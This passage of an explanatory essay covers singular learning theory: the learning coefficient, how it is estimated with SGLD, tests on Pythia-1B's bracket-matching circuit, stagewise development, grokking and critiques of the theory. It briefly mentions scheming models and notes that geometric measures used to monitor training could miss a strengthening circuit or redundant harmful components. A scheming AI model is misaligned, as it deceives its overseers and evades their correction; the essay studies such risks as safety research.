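λ is a different quantity from curvature, which is what flatness usually refers to, even though people often describe solutions with a low λ as flat. The bowl 100u² has 100 times the curvature of u², but λ is 1/2 for both because the good settings in the narrower bowl take up a tenth as much volume at every tolerance. The narrower bowl adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the free energy regardless of n, whereas the amount a higher λ adds keeps growing with n.

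The earlier example where ab had to equal 1 shows the same thing. The loss curves much more sharply at (4, 0.25) than at (1, 1), but λ is 1/2 at both. The step size can therefore determine which solution SGD reaches even when λ is the same for both.

Minima with the same curvature can also have different λs. The curvature at the minimum is zero for both u⁴ and u⁶, but λ is 1/4 for u⁴ and 1/6 for u⁶. Halving the scale of a parameter changes the curvature without changing the model. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, which makes it a better candidate than curvature for a property of the solution itself.

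λ is more closely related to description length. Picking out the settings within a tolerance ε takes about −log₂ V(ε) bits, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. Lau and colleagues explain that λ is the number of extra bits needed each time we halve an already small error. This is one bit for u² + v² and a quarter of a bit for u⁴. λ measures how fast the description grows, so two solutions with the same λ can need different numbers of bits at any given tolerance.

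λ also differs from Kolmogorov complexity because it depends on how the network represents the function, whereas the length of the shortest program depends only on the function, up to a constant for the choice of programming language. For example, a model that predicts w times its input and a model that predicts a² times its input can both compute the function that is always 0, but λ is 1/2 for the first and 1/4 for the second.

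The theory makes the earlier calculation about schemers more definite in one respect. When losses are equal, each extra unit of λ divides a solution's weight by about n. With a million examples, this is a penalty of about 20 bits. But the theory does not give the λ of a schemer or of an honest model, so it does not predict which one a Bayesian learner would choose.

A low λ also doesn't imply that a solution is safe or easy to understand. Levine stresses that nothing in the theory guarantees that the selected solution is the intended one. He proposes a small test of whether solutions with low λ are at least easier to understand. Networks that learn modular addition (adding numbers on a clock face) often use an algorithm based on waves of different frequencies, which researchers have read from the weights. The open problem is whether, in a particular small network, every perfect solution that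 is near a wave-based one and has the lowest possible λ also uses waves. The first interesting case has five numbers on the clock face and nine hidden neurons. A counterexample would show that a solution can have the lowest possible λ without using the mechanism that researchers know how to read.

### How the theory reached AI safety

Watanabe had neural networks in mind from the beginning. He introduced the learning coefficient in 2001 and published a general theory in his 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. For years, the people who worked on it were mostly his students and a few collaborators in Japan. They calculated λ for many kinds of statistical model, including mixtures and matrix factorisations, but deep nonlinear networks remained too difficult.

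Murfet was an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne. He told Filan that when he first opened Watanabe's book, he thought its claim that geometry is useful for statistics could not be true, and he put it away. He returned to it after the Go program AlphaGo and an early paper on scaling laws convinced him that deep learning might have deep scientific content. With the statistician Susan Wei and his student Edmund Lau, he began to investigate what they could learn from the theory about modern networks, and his main interest was mathematical.

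Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel prompted the connection to safety by asking Murfet whether the theory could help with alignment. Murfet first answered, "no, I don't think it is useful for alignment". The alignment literature he found easiest to follow was mathematical work on idealised agents, which seemed far from statistics. He changed his mind after reading more about the problem, partly because he expected AI capabilities to keep improving.

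In mid-2023, Murfet outlined how phase transitions might help researchers understand the way structure forms inside a network, much as developmental biologists study how an organism forms. Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and several of Murfet's students developed this into a research agenda called developmental interpretability. A week of public lectures that summer introduced the theory to many people in AI safety, including Filan.

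Much of the work now takes place at Timaeus, a research organisation that applies SLT to AI safety. *The Local Learning Coefficient* had five authors, two of whom worked at Timaeus in 2023, while Murfet was still at Melbourne. Murfet had joined Timaeus by January 2026, when he and George Wang published *Patterning*.

This history gives some support to premise 4. Watanabe built the theory to solve a problem in statistics, and Murfet took it up before he saw any use for it in safety. A researcher who chose topics by their relevance to alignment could easily have rejected it, as Murfet did at first. But how much the history supports the premise depends on how useful the theory turns out to be, and the people who have tried to show that it is useful since 2023 have been doing directed research.

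## Measuring the learning coefficient in trained networks

Applying singular learning theory to a particular network requires knowing its λ. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains that the only known way to calculate λ exactly is to resolve the singularities of the loss, which is impractical for most networks. Estimating the volume of good settings by random guessing is also impractical. For a bowl-shaped loss with 1,000 parameters, λ is 500, so making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks the volume by a factor of 10⁵⁰⁰, and random guesses would almost never land inside it.

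Lau and colleagues made λ measurable by restricting it to the neighbourhood of one trained parameter setting and estimating it from an average loss instead of a volume. Much of the work applying the theory to real networks relies on their estimate of this local learning coefficient (LLC).

### From a volume to an average loss

If many weight settings close to a trained network's are almost as good, randomly disturbing the network's weights should raise the loss only slightly. The estimator disturbs the weights in a controlled way and measures how much the loss rises.

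Suppose we draw settings near the trained one with probability proportional to e^(−tK), where K is a setting's excess loss and t is a large number. Under the volume law with m = 1, the volume of settings with an excess loss close to K is proportional to K^(λ−1). The average K over the draws is then λ/t, so multiplying it by t gives λ. For the bowl u² + v² with t = 1,000, the average excess loss is 0.001, so λ is 1. For u⁴ with the same t, the average is 0.00025, so λ is 1/4.

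The estimator has the same form:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the draws − loss of the trained network)

Here n is the number of training examples, β is the inverse temperature, and nβ corresponds to t. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n because Watanabe had shown that the average loss at this temperature matches the leading terms of the free energy. With 100,000 examples, nβ is about 8,700. If the average loss of the draws is 0.01 higher than the trained network's loss, the estimated λ is about 87.

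The draws also have to stay near the trained setting w*, or they would measure other solutions as well. Lau and colleagues therefore add a pull of strength γ toward w*. They produce the draws by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise:

change in w = −(η/2) × [nβ × gradient of the batch loss + γ(w − w*)] + random noise of variance η

The whole procedure has four steps.

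1. Start at the trained setting and record its loss.
2. Take many SGLD steps, each on a small batch of examples.
3. Discard the early steps, during which the draws are still spreading out.
4. Average the loss over the remaining steps, subtract the starting loss and multiply by nβ.

Each SGLD step costs roughly as much as a step of ordinary training, so the method is affordable for large networks.

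### How the settings change the answer

Someone has to choose the temperature, the strength of the pull, the step size and the number of draws, and each choice affects the estimate. For a bowl-shaped loss, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give an exact formula. A direction in which the loss has curvature μ contributes

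½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate. Its contribution to the true λ is ½ as long as μ is positive, however small. The table shows what the estimator would report for one direction when nβ is 636.

| Curvature of the direction | Weak pull (γ = 1) | Moderate pull (γ = 100) | Very strong pull (γ = 700,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.000005 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

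A strong pull keeps gently curved directions out of the count, while a weak one may let the draws wander into other parts of the landscape. Raising nβ, like weakening the pull, brings more gently curved directions into the count. The estimate therefore depends on how steep the bowl is, although λ doesn't.

Large steps make the estimate too high. With a curvature of 10, nβ = 636 and γ = 100, a step size of 10⁻⁴ inflates a direction's contribution by about 19%, and a step size of 10⁻³ makes the weights diverge. Small steps make the estimate too low if the run is too short. At a step size of 10⁻⁵, a direction with a curvature of 0.01 needs nearly 3,000 steps to come within 5% of its full variance.

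Taking more draws reduces the random error, but it helps only once the draws have finished spreading. In many runs on a language model, Ji and colleagues compared averages over every step with averages over only the last 60. The ranking of the network's parts hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.994, but the estimates from the last 60 steps were typically almost twice as large. The loss was still rising during those 60 steps in about 90% of the runs.

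The method also assumes that the trained network is at a local minimum of the loss. If it isn't, SGLD may find nearby parameters with lower loss, and the estimate can come out negative even though λ cannot be negative.

### Networks with known answers

Deep linear networks are the main test case because researchers know their exact λ from a formula Miki Aoyagi published in 2024. These networks have no nonlinear steps, so a single layer could compute the same function, but the parameter settings that fit perfectly form complicated shapes. Lau and colleagues' estimates closely matched the formula for networks of up to 100 million parameters. Starting from a solution found by SGD made no visible difference to the accuracy, even though the method then uses the training data twice.

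Hitchcock and Hoogland point out a weakness in this test. Perfect settings of the same network can have different λs, and Aoyagi's formula gives only the smallest. Lau and colleagues generated their settings at random, so the formula gave them only a lower bound on the correct λ for each setting.

Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark for which they know the exact value of λ. One part uses settings constructed to have the smallest possible λ, in networks of roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters. The other uses more typical perfect settings, whose λ they could calculate only for networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. They tested five sampling methods, including plain SGLD and two variants that adapt the step size for each weight, as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do.

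All five methods were right on average at some step size. But many plain SGLD runs failed numerically at the step sizes where the method was close to correct for the smallest-λ settings. The RMSProp and Adam variants were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less from run to run. They were also better at ranking pairs of networks by λ. Correct ranking is often enough in practice, since researchers usually want to know whether λ has gone up or down.

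No method was best at every setting. Plain SGLD consistently underestimated λ at the settings with the smallest λ but was accurate at the typical ones, where the RMSProp and Adam variants overestimated λ. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp variant partly because its failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, its estimates are orders of magnitude above the theoretical maximum of half the number of parameters. In a small language model, plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values without warning.

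It is also unclear why these methods work. The usual proofs that SGLD samples correctly require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance from some point. This fails even for the model that multiplies its input by a and then by b. Its loss (ab − 1)² contains the term a²b², so the gradient grows roughly with the cube of the distance when a and b increase together. On such a loss, a chain that moves too far out overshoots by more at every step. Mathematicians have proved that the full-gradient version of SGLD diverges when the gradient grows this fast. The good results therefore depend on the draws staying close to the starting point throughout the run, and nobody has proved that they will.

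Kurumadani's upper bounds provide another check on estimates for some networks with one hidden layer, since an estimate well above the bound must be wrong. The bound matches known exact values when the network has a single input, but it can be too high with more inputs.

In most other networks, researchers can only compare estimates with one another. Lau and colleagues did this for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, trained on small photographs. Larger step sizes, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower estimated λ and better accuracy on new images. The training loss could not have shown this difference, because it reached zero in most of the runs. These results suggest that the estimate reflects something about the inductive bias of SGD, but they don't show that the estimated values are correct, and another measure of flatness might have shown the same pattern.

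### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

Researchers have applied the estimator and related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model (a model that scores other models' answers). According to Ji and colleagues, none of this large-scale work compared the estimates with an independently identified mechanism. They therefore made this comparison on Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters and 154 saved training checkpoints.

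The task was to close nested brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket has to be ")". The fully trained model's top prediction was the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

The model has 144 components across 16 layers. Each layer has eight attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and one MLP, which processes each position separately. Ji and colleagues used standard mechanistic interpretability methods, such as removing a component's output and seeing what changes, to identify 26 components that perform the task in five stages.

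| Job in the circuit | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode each bracket | The first layer's MLP and all eight of its heads |
| Keep track of which brackets are open | Five MLPs and three heads |
| Read which type of bracket has to close next | Five heads |
| Turn that type into a closing bracket | One MLP |
| Shape the final prediction | Three MLPs |

They tested this account on new strings. Erasing the directions in which the network recorded the open brackets lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at about 60%. They did all of this without the LLC, so the circuit is a fair standard for judging the LLC.

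#### The draws leave the neighbourhood

Ji and colleagues then checked whether the SGLD draws stay where the model still makes the same predictions. They defined a safe region by fixed limits on how much a draw may change the predictions, loss, accuracy and weights. They tested five components and the full model at four checkpoints, for 24 conditions in total, with two runs of 160 steps per condition. They took the settings from the standard software for LLC estimation, with γ = 100, nβ = 636 and a step size of 10⁻⁵.

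None of the 48 runs ended inside the safe region. The weights had typically moved by about three times their usual size. The estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 conditions, with a median of −172, because the gradient part of the update had in effect fine-tuned the model on the test strings. The loss on closing brackets fell from 1.38 to 0.81 for the full model at the last checkpoint. A step size ten times larger moved the weights further, and the full model and the MLPs diverged.

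A stronger pull could hold the draws inside the region, but γ would have to be about 700,000. At that strength the gradient of the loss has almost no influence, and the draws are just random noise around the starting point, with a spread set by the pull (in Bayesian terms, draws from the prior). A direction that should count for ½ then counts for almost nothing, as the last column of the earlier table shows.

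The test seems unfair to the estimator, because Pythia-1B was trained on ordinary text and so was not at a low point of the loss for bracket strings. The estimates might be negative less often on its own training data, but the problem of distance would remain. The noise alone moves each weight by about √(160 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.04 in 160 steps, whatever the data, which is already far more than the model can tolerate. Ji and colleagues also used SGLD without the RMSProp rescaling that Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend, so their result does not show how that variant would perform.

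#### Comparing geometry with causal effects

Ji and colleagues stayed inside the region by replacing SGLD with small random changes to one component at a time and excluding any that broke the limits. They measured how much a change altered the model's predictions, rather than the ordinary loss. This measure can't be negative and is zero at the trained setting, where they started, so that setting is an exact minimum.

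The Fisher information is the curvature of this measure, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Ji and colleagues measured the Fisher information for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. They compared it with each component's causal effect, which is how much the predictions change when they remove the component's output.

At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by a carefully sampled LLC estimate gave an order similar to ranking them by causal effect, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where nobody had identified the circuit.

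They also tested whether a component's geometry changes at the same points in training as its causal effect. For each component, they correlated the changes in geometry between neighbouring checkpoints with the changes in causal effect, controlling for the model's loss, weight size and training step. For the Fisher trace, the correlation was positive for 97% of components, with a median of 0.51. The median was only slightly higher inside the circuit (0.56) than outside it (0.49).

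Much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the model. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own causal effect with the median effect of all the components, the correlation was still 0.50. This comparison slightly understates the component-specific link, because a median over 144 components is less noisy than the effect of any one of them. When they instead used the causal effect of another component chosen at random, the correlation was 0.26. The Fisher trace therefore carries some information about the particular component, but a rise in it mostly reflects a change in the model as a whole.

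Two other measures based on Fisher information were much more specific. One is the curvature for scaling a component's whole output. The other is the number of noticeably curved directions, which is what the LLC formula gives for a bowl when nβ is very large.

| Measure | Correlation with the component's own causal effect | With the median effect across the model | With a random other component's effect |
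|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Count of curved directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Curvature for scaling the output | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, since turning a component's output down slightly is a mild version of removing it. The count is closer to what λ should measure according to the theory, but it worked badly for components inside the circuit, where it would be most useful. Its correlation with causal effects was only 0.09 there, compared with 0.47 for components outside the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by relying more heavily on directions that are already curved, which increases the trace but adds no new ones to count. Someone who used the count to monitor training could therefore miss an existing circuit growing stronger.

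Measuring each head separately also misses redundancy. The eight heads in the first layer do overlapping work, so removing all of them does far more damage than the separate removals combined. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of their separate effects, but only 0.03 with their joint effect. If a harmful behaviour relied on similarly redundant components, measuring them one at a time could badly underestimate their importance.

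### Does the estimate add anything to curvature?

In theory, λ captures structure that curvature misses. The product model with correct answer 0 has no curvature where its two lines of perfect settings cross, so a formula based on curvature gives 0 there, but λ is 1/2. If both weights range from −1 to 1 and there is no pull, the estimator with nβ = 636 would return about 0.38, which is too low but much closer than 0. The results on deep linear networks are further evidence that the estimator can detect this kind of structure.

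Ji and colleagues found that very little besides curvature contributed to the LLC estimate in Pythia-1B. When they moved weights by about 2.5% of their usual size, they could predict the effect from the Fisher information to within about 0.04%. At 20%, the typical error was 2.5%. Their LLC estimate at the final checkpoint ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997. With a larger nβ, the estimate behaves more like a count than a sum and no longer follows the trace, but they could still calculate it from the Fisher information. In the settings they checked, everything beyond curvature typically made up less than 0.1% of the estimate.

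The count also never levelled off. Over much of the tested range, it grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in nβ, because the model's directions vary in curvature with no clear gap between curved and flat ones. This makes it hard to give even an approximate λ for a component of Pythia-1B. Any reported value has to be accompanied by the temperature and the pull used to produce it.

The choice of coordinates also affects the estimates, but not λ itself. When Ji and colleagues disturbed all weights by the same absolute amount, instead of in proportion to their usual size, the correlation with causal effects rose from 0.64 to 0.86 on the bracket strings and from 0.16 to 0.56 on natural text. This also changed the overall size of the disturbances, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the coordinates.

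These results make Fisher information a serious alternative to the LLC for studying the components of a language model. The two measures nearly agree close to the trained weights, and researchers can compute Fisher information without a sampler, which may drift away from those weights. Researchers already used Fisher information to measure how important parameters are, so the LLC's agreement with the Fisher trace is not by itself evidence that singular learning theory has contributed anything new.

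There are some reasons not to dismiss the LLC. Ji and colleagues studied one model on one artificial task. Their samples also spread out from the checkpoint in random directions, so the samples would probably miss a narrow, curving valley of low-loss parameters leading away from it. For pairs of components, Ji and colleagues found a weak signal that curvature did not capture. A measure of how each component alters the network's response to the other correlated at about 0.16 with the extra effect of removing both, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

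The SGLD runs that left the safe region also gave some information. In an earlier sweep over all components and checkpoints, their estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the model's growing ability to represent how far back the last open bracket was. None of the local measures tracked this ability. But the correlation fell to 0.02 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so the estimates followed the broad trend but could not be used to date particular steps in learning. The stages of learning that researchers have seen in LLC curves for small models could thus be real even if the numbers are poor estimates of λ.

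The best reason to prefer λ to Fisher information is that λ appears in the free energy formula, which predicts which of two solutions a Bayesian learner will favour. Ji and colleagues tested whether geometry identifies important components within a single solution, so they did not test that prediction.

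## Whether a Bayesian theory describes gradient descent

The free energy formula describes a Bayesian learner, which weighs all parameter settings at once, whereas SGD keeps a single setting and updates it. Murfet told Filan that there is not yet a rigorous argument leading from the Bayesian learner to SGD. Whether the formula still describes training well is therefore mostly an empirical question, and experiments so far have had mixed results.

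### What separates the posterior from a training run

The two-weight model shows how Bayesian inference and gradient descent can differ. Suppose the weights have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Once the learner knows that the input (1, 1) has the answer 2, the posterior lies along the line w1 + w2 = 2. Its predictions on the new input (1, 0) have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, while gradient descent from (0, 0) always predicts 1.

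However, if we draw the starting weights from the prior and repeat the training many times, the endpoints have exactly the posterior's distribution, because each run goes straight across the trough and leaves w1 − w2 unchanged. With the rule that moves w1 three times as fast, the endpoints give predictions with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.79, which no longer match the posterior's. In this model, Bayes' rule describes a large collection of runs, and only for the right update rule.

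At least four more things would have to be roughly true for the free energy formula to describe a single run of a real network.

- Something in training has to play the part of n, the number of examples. The number of steps is a natural candidate if the network sees each example once. If it goes through a fixed dataset repeatedly, n never changes.
- n has to be large enough for the main terms of the formula to outweigh the ones it leaves out, which include the influence of the prior.
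- The run has to be able to reach the solution with the lower free energy in the time available, even if a region of high loss lies in between.
- The noise in the updates has to make the run visit regions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability.

According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would follow Langevin dynamics, the process that SGLD imitates, if its gradient noise were the same everywhere and equally strong in all directions. SGD's noise does not meet these conditions. When a model fits every example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero, so the noise vanishes and SGD stops, whereas a Langevin run would keep drifting among low-loss parameters.

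*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a well-chosen constant step size can approximate a posterior. But the analysis covers a run that moves toward one optimum and then fluctuates around it. It doesn't address which optimum the run reaches, which is the question for safety.

### Comparing many runs with the posterior

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested on a large scale how closely SGD matches the posterior. They typically trained each network between 10,000 and a million times from random starting weights, on two-class problems with images, film reviews and other data. They stopped most runs once the network classified every training example correctly, and counted two trained networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to a fixed test set. They then estimated each function's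 posterior probability using the mathematics of infinitely wide networks.

The functions that SGD found most often also had high posterior probability. This held for several architectures and for variants of SGD such as Adam. The agreement is impressive because the posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training data can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Mingard and colleagues concluded that inductive bias comes mainly from how an architecture maps parameters to functions, and that the optimiser and batch size make smaller but measurable differences.

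This supports a Bayesian description of training in general, but the experiment did not test singular learning theory, since it did not involve λ and covered only the end of training. The networks were also fairly wide, to suit the approximation, and Mingard and colleagues cite other work that found larger differences for networks of finite width. Another limitation, for safety, is that a million runs are too few to measure how often SGD finds a function that turns up less than once in a million runs.

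### A prediction about polygons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) studies a network small enough to calculate λ exactly. The network receives six numbers, only one of them nonzero, compresses them into two, and is trained to reconstruct the original six. It assigns each input an arrow in a plane, and in the important solutions the tips of the arrows form the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five of the inputs and leaves out the sixth.

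| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with a constant guess for the sixth input | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The hexagon's λ is 3/2 higher than the plain pentagon's because it pins down three more parameters: the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and one constant. Chen and colleagues calculated from the free energy formula that the posterior should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. When they sampled the posterior, using ten datasets of each size, it switched between 600 and 700. The prediction held at a modest n, although the network has only 18 parameters.

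Chen and colleagues trained with SGD on 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon over the pentagon. They started some runs near a four-cornered solution to make changes easier to see. The loss levelled off at the values of the known polygons and then dropped, while the estimated λ rose, which is the order the theory leads us to expect. But they never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon, the only switch whose timing they had confirmed for the posterior.

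They suggest that SGD may miss a Bayesian transition if the two solutions are far apart or separated by high loss. They therefore propose the weaker Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that whenever SGD moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some sample size. Their analysis supported this for most of the moves they saw and was inconclusive for two. Even if the hypothesis is true, a developer could use it only to rule out some transitions, not to forecast that one will happen.

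The pauses are weaker evidence for the Bayesian account than they seem, because the gradient is zero at each polygon, and any gradient method slows down near such a point, whatever the point's λ.

### Stages in small transformers

For larger networks, researchers have mostly started from estimates of the LLC and looked for a pattern. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the estimate through the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They marked a stage boundary wherever the curve briefly flattened, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

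| Training steps | What changed in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned to predict the next token (a word or word-fragment) from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common short phrases and began to use the position of each token |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token developed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Heads that continue repeated sequences developed, and the model made better use of earlier text |
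| After 17,000 | They found no significant change |

Runs with other random seeds had similar stages. A second network, with about 50,000 parameters, learned regression problems and also went through five stages. In that network, measures of curvature did not show the clear boundaries between stages that the LLC did. This is some evidence that the LLC can detect more than curvature, although Ji and colleagues found little sign of this in Pythia-1B.

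The theory suggested where to look for stages but did not predict what they would be. Hoogland and colleagues interpreted each stage after finding it, and they already knew from earlier research that such a model forms heads for repeated sequences. A network changes throughout training, so a search with many measures will probably find a change in most stages. They call the connection with Bayesian transitions an analogy and say that researchers still need to establish a causal link between the LLC and the changes in structure.

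The estimated LLC also fell in some stages, including the third stage of the language model. This does not fit the usual sequence, in which the loss falls and λ rises. If a new solution has both a lower loss and a lower λ, the main terms of the formula give it a lower free energy at every n, so more data cannot cause the switch. A move to a lower λ at equal loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues consider a full explanation an open problem. In the regression network, many weights in the normalisation layers shrank to zero during the third and fourth stages. That would leave the output insensitive to many other weights, which may explain part of the fall in that network's estimated LLC.

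Murfet said in 2024 that nobody knew whether these transitions matter in very large models, whose loss curves are mostly smooth. He guesses that such a model learns many things at once. One part may pause at a critical point while another steadily memorises the names of US presidents, so the total loss never levels off. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because when no transition is found, one might still have occurred in some smaller part of the network.

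### A general solution that fades

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a task with two well-understood solutions. Each training sequence contains 16 pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule from a fixed list, and a transformer predicts each output from the pairs before it. The transformer can memorise the list and work out which rule applies, or it can estimate the rule from scratch. Estimating also works for rules not on the list, but memorising gives a lower training loss.

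Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on lists of one to 32,768 rules, and on an unlimited supply of rules. With lists of intermediate length, the transformers first approached the general method and then moved toward memorising, so their predictions for new rules got worse late in training.

Other researchers had already observed this, so the theory did not predict it. Carroll and colleagues explain it by the trade-off in the free energy formula, in which the general method is simpler but less accurate, so it has the advantage early on and loses it later. If they are right, the memorising solution should have the higher λ, and they report that their LLC estimates support this. This is better evidence than fitting an explanation to the loss curve, because the estimates could have contradicted the explanation.

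Some explanations don't need a Bayesian learner. For a similar classification task, other researchers have proposed a model in which the network simply acquires the general method faster. Using λ and the loss to calculate when the switch happens, as Chen and colleagues did for the hexagon, would be a good way to tell the two kinds of explanation apart.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time and then suddenly generalises. The standard example is modular addition. The number of training examples, n, is fixed throughout, so the free energies in the usual Bayesian account are fixed too and can't explain why the switch happens late in training instead of early.

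Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, therefore use λ only to rank the memorising and generalising solutions, and leave the timing to the dynamics of SGD. They derive exact formulas for networks with one hidden layer in which each neuron squares its input. For adding on a clock face with p numbers and K hidden neurons, a solution without special structure has

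λ = K(3p − 1)/2

as long as K is not too large. With five numbers and nine neurons, λ is 63, compared with 67.5 for a regular model with the same 135 parameters. The whole difference comes from one freedom per neuron, the sort of rescaling that Murfet calls boring. A solution that needs fewer distinct neurons can have a lower λ.

Cullen and colleagues use further formulas for the two kinds of solution to conclude that the generalising one has the lower λ and that a Bayesian learner should favour it. They also report that LLC estimates made from the training data tracked the onset of generalisation, though this is an observation and not a result derived from the theory.

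Cullen and colleagues also apply Watanabe's geometry to the loss on a fixed training set, where memorising and generalising networks are both nearly perfect. Watanabe's formula is about a model's expected loss on new examples, and by that measure the memorising network is worse. Their approach may well be right for grokking, but the original theorem does not guarantee that it works.

### Does a low λ mean a simple function?

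Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. He accepts Bayesian learning as a model of SGD, partly because of experiments in a paper he co-authored with Mingard. He mainly objects that a solution with a low λ need not be a simple function.

His example is a polynomial of degree four. Its constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two other parameters, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. He claims that the solution x⁴ has a lower λ than simpler ones because more directions leave it unchanged. This seems wrong. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, the excess error behaves like a sum of five squares, one for each coefficient. Each square contributes 1/2 under Watanabe's rules for sums and products, whether or not its coefficient is zero,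 so λ is 5/2 for both the constant 1 and x⁴.

The objection still holds, because we can build an example that works. Suppose a model with one weight w predicts (1 − w²)x². It computes x² at w = 0 and the constant 0 at w = 1. Near w = 0 the excess error is proportional to w⁴, so λ is 1/4, while near w = 1 it is proportional to (w − 1)², so λ is 1/2. A Bayesian learner's excess error after n examples is about λ/n, so this model needs half as many examples to learn x² as to learn 0, which most people would call the simpler function.

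Skalse concludes that an explanation of generalisation has to start with an architecture's particular map from parameters to functions. He thinks that if we assume this map favours simple functions, we no longer need singular learning theory.

Murfet replied that the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, provided that its results carry over to SGD and to realistic amounts of data. He agreed that it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise well on real datasets. Skalse answered that this was exactly his criticism. He also accepted that in real networks a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity, though the theorems do not show it. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, added that the research Skalse prefers could itself count as learning theory for singular models, which is fair but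 does not supply the missing explanation.

A commenter on the post disagreed with Skalse, arguing that SGD and Bayesian sampling are very different because networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise even though a generalising solution is available. Another reader replied that the memorising solution also has some posterior probability, so Bayesian sampling should occasionally produce it too. Settling this would require comparing how often training produces the memorising solution with that solution's posterior probability.

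Skalse also doubts that the posterior concentrates at the most singular points with realistic amounts of data. He might be right, because a result about the limit can be true and have no practical use. An example is the loss u²v², with both weights between −1 and 1, which is zero along two lines that cross at the origin. Among settings with loss below 0.0001, only 18% have both weights within 0.1 of the origin. The share is 55% for a loss below 10⁻⁸, and it reaches 90% only at about 10⁻³⁹, which corresponds to roughly 10³⁹ examples. Concentration is much faster where λ is lower at the most singular point than at nearby minima.

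### Are real networks singular enough?

Dmitry Vaintrob develops this worry in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He too is willing to treat training as Bayesian learning, but he objects that the theorems fix the number of parameters and let n go to infinity, while real networks have enormously many parameters. He argues that in the worst case, the n needed to guarantee the formula's accuracy grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

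He also argues that real losses are only approximately singular. Suppose the excess error is u⁴ + δu², where δ is a small positive number. If δ were zero, λ would be 1/4, but for any positive δ it is 1/2. With δ = 0.001, the learner still behaves roughly as if λ were 1/4 until n is around 1/δ², or a million.

An approximate singularity can therefore be useful over a range of n. Vaintrob accepts this when a clear gap separates the large effects from the small ones. But if a network has many directions, with values of δ spread over every scale, then at any n some directions' contributions to λ are changing from 1/4 to 1/2, and the effective λ never settles. Ji and colleagues saw something like this in Pythia-1B, where the number of curved directions kept growing.

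Vaintrob's first example is learning a large matrix as a product of two smaller ones. In matrices from trained networks, the strengths of the patterns fall off gradually, with no gap between strong and weak. If we set the weak patterns to exactly zero, as a singular model requires, the formula gives the wrong result even for the growth rate of the free energy. The second example is modular addition. Physicists' methods for systems with many similar parts predict that each neuron's weights behave like a random draw from one shared distribution, and experiments match this prediction. The main term of the free energy is then an amount per neuron, which need not be rational, whereas λ always is.

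He outlines both arguments but omits much of the mathematics. He also lists ways to rescue the theory in the matrix case; for example, the few strengths outside the smooth pattern may matter most. Chen and colleagues' success at 600 examples shows that the formula can work well before the limit, but their network is tiny and its singularities are exact. For large networks, Vaintrob's objection seems the most serious of these criticisms, because it would apply even if SGD were a perfect Bayesian sampler.

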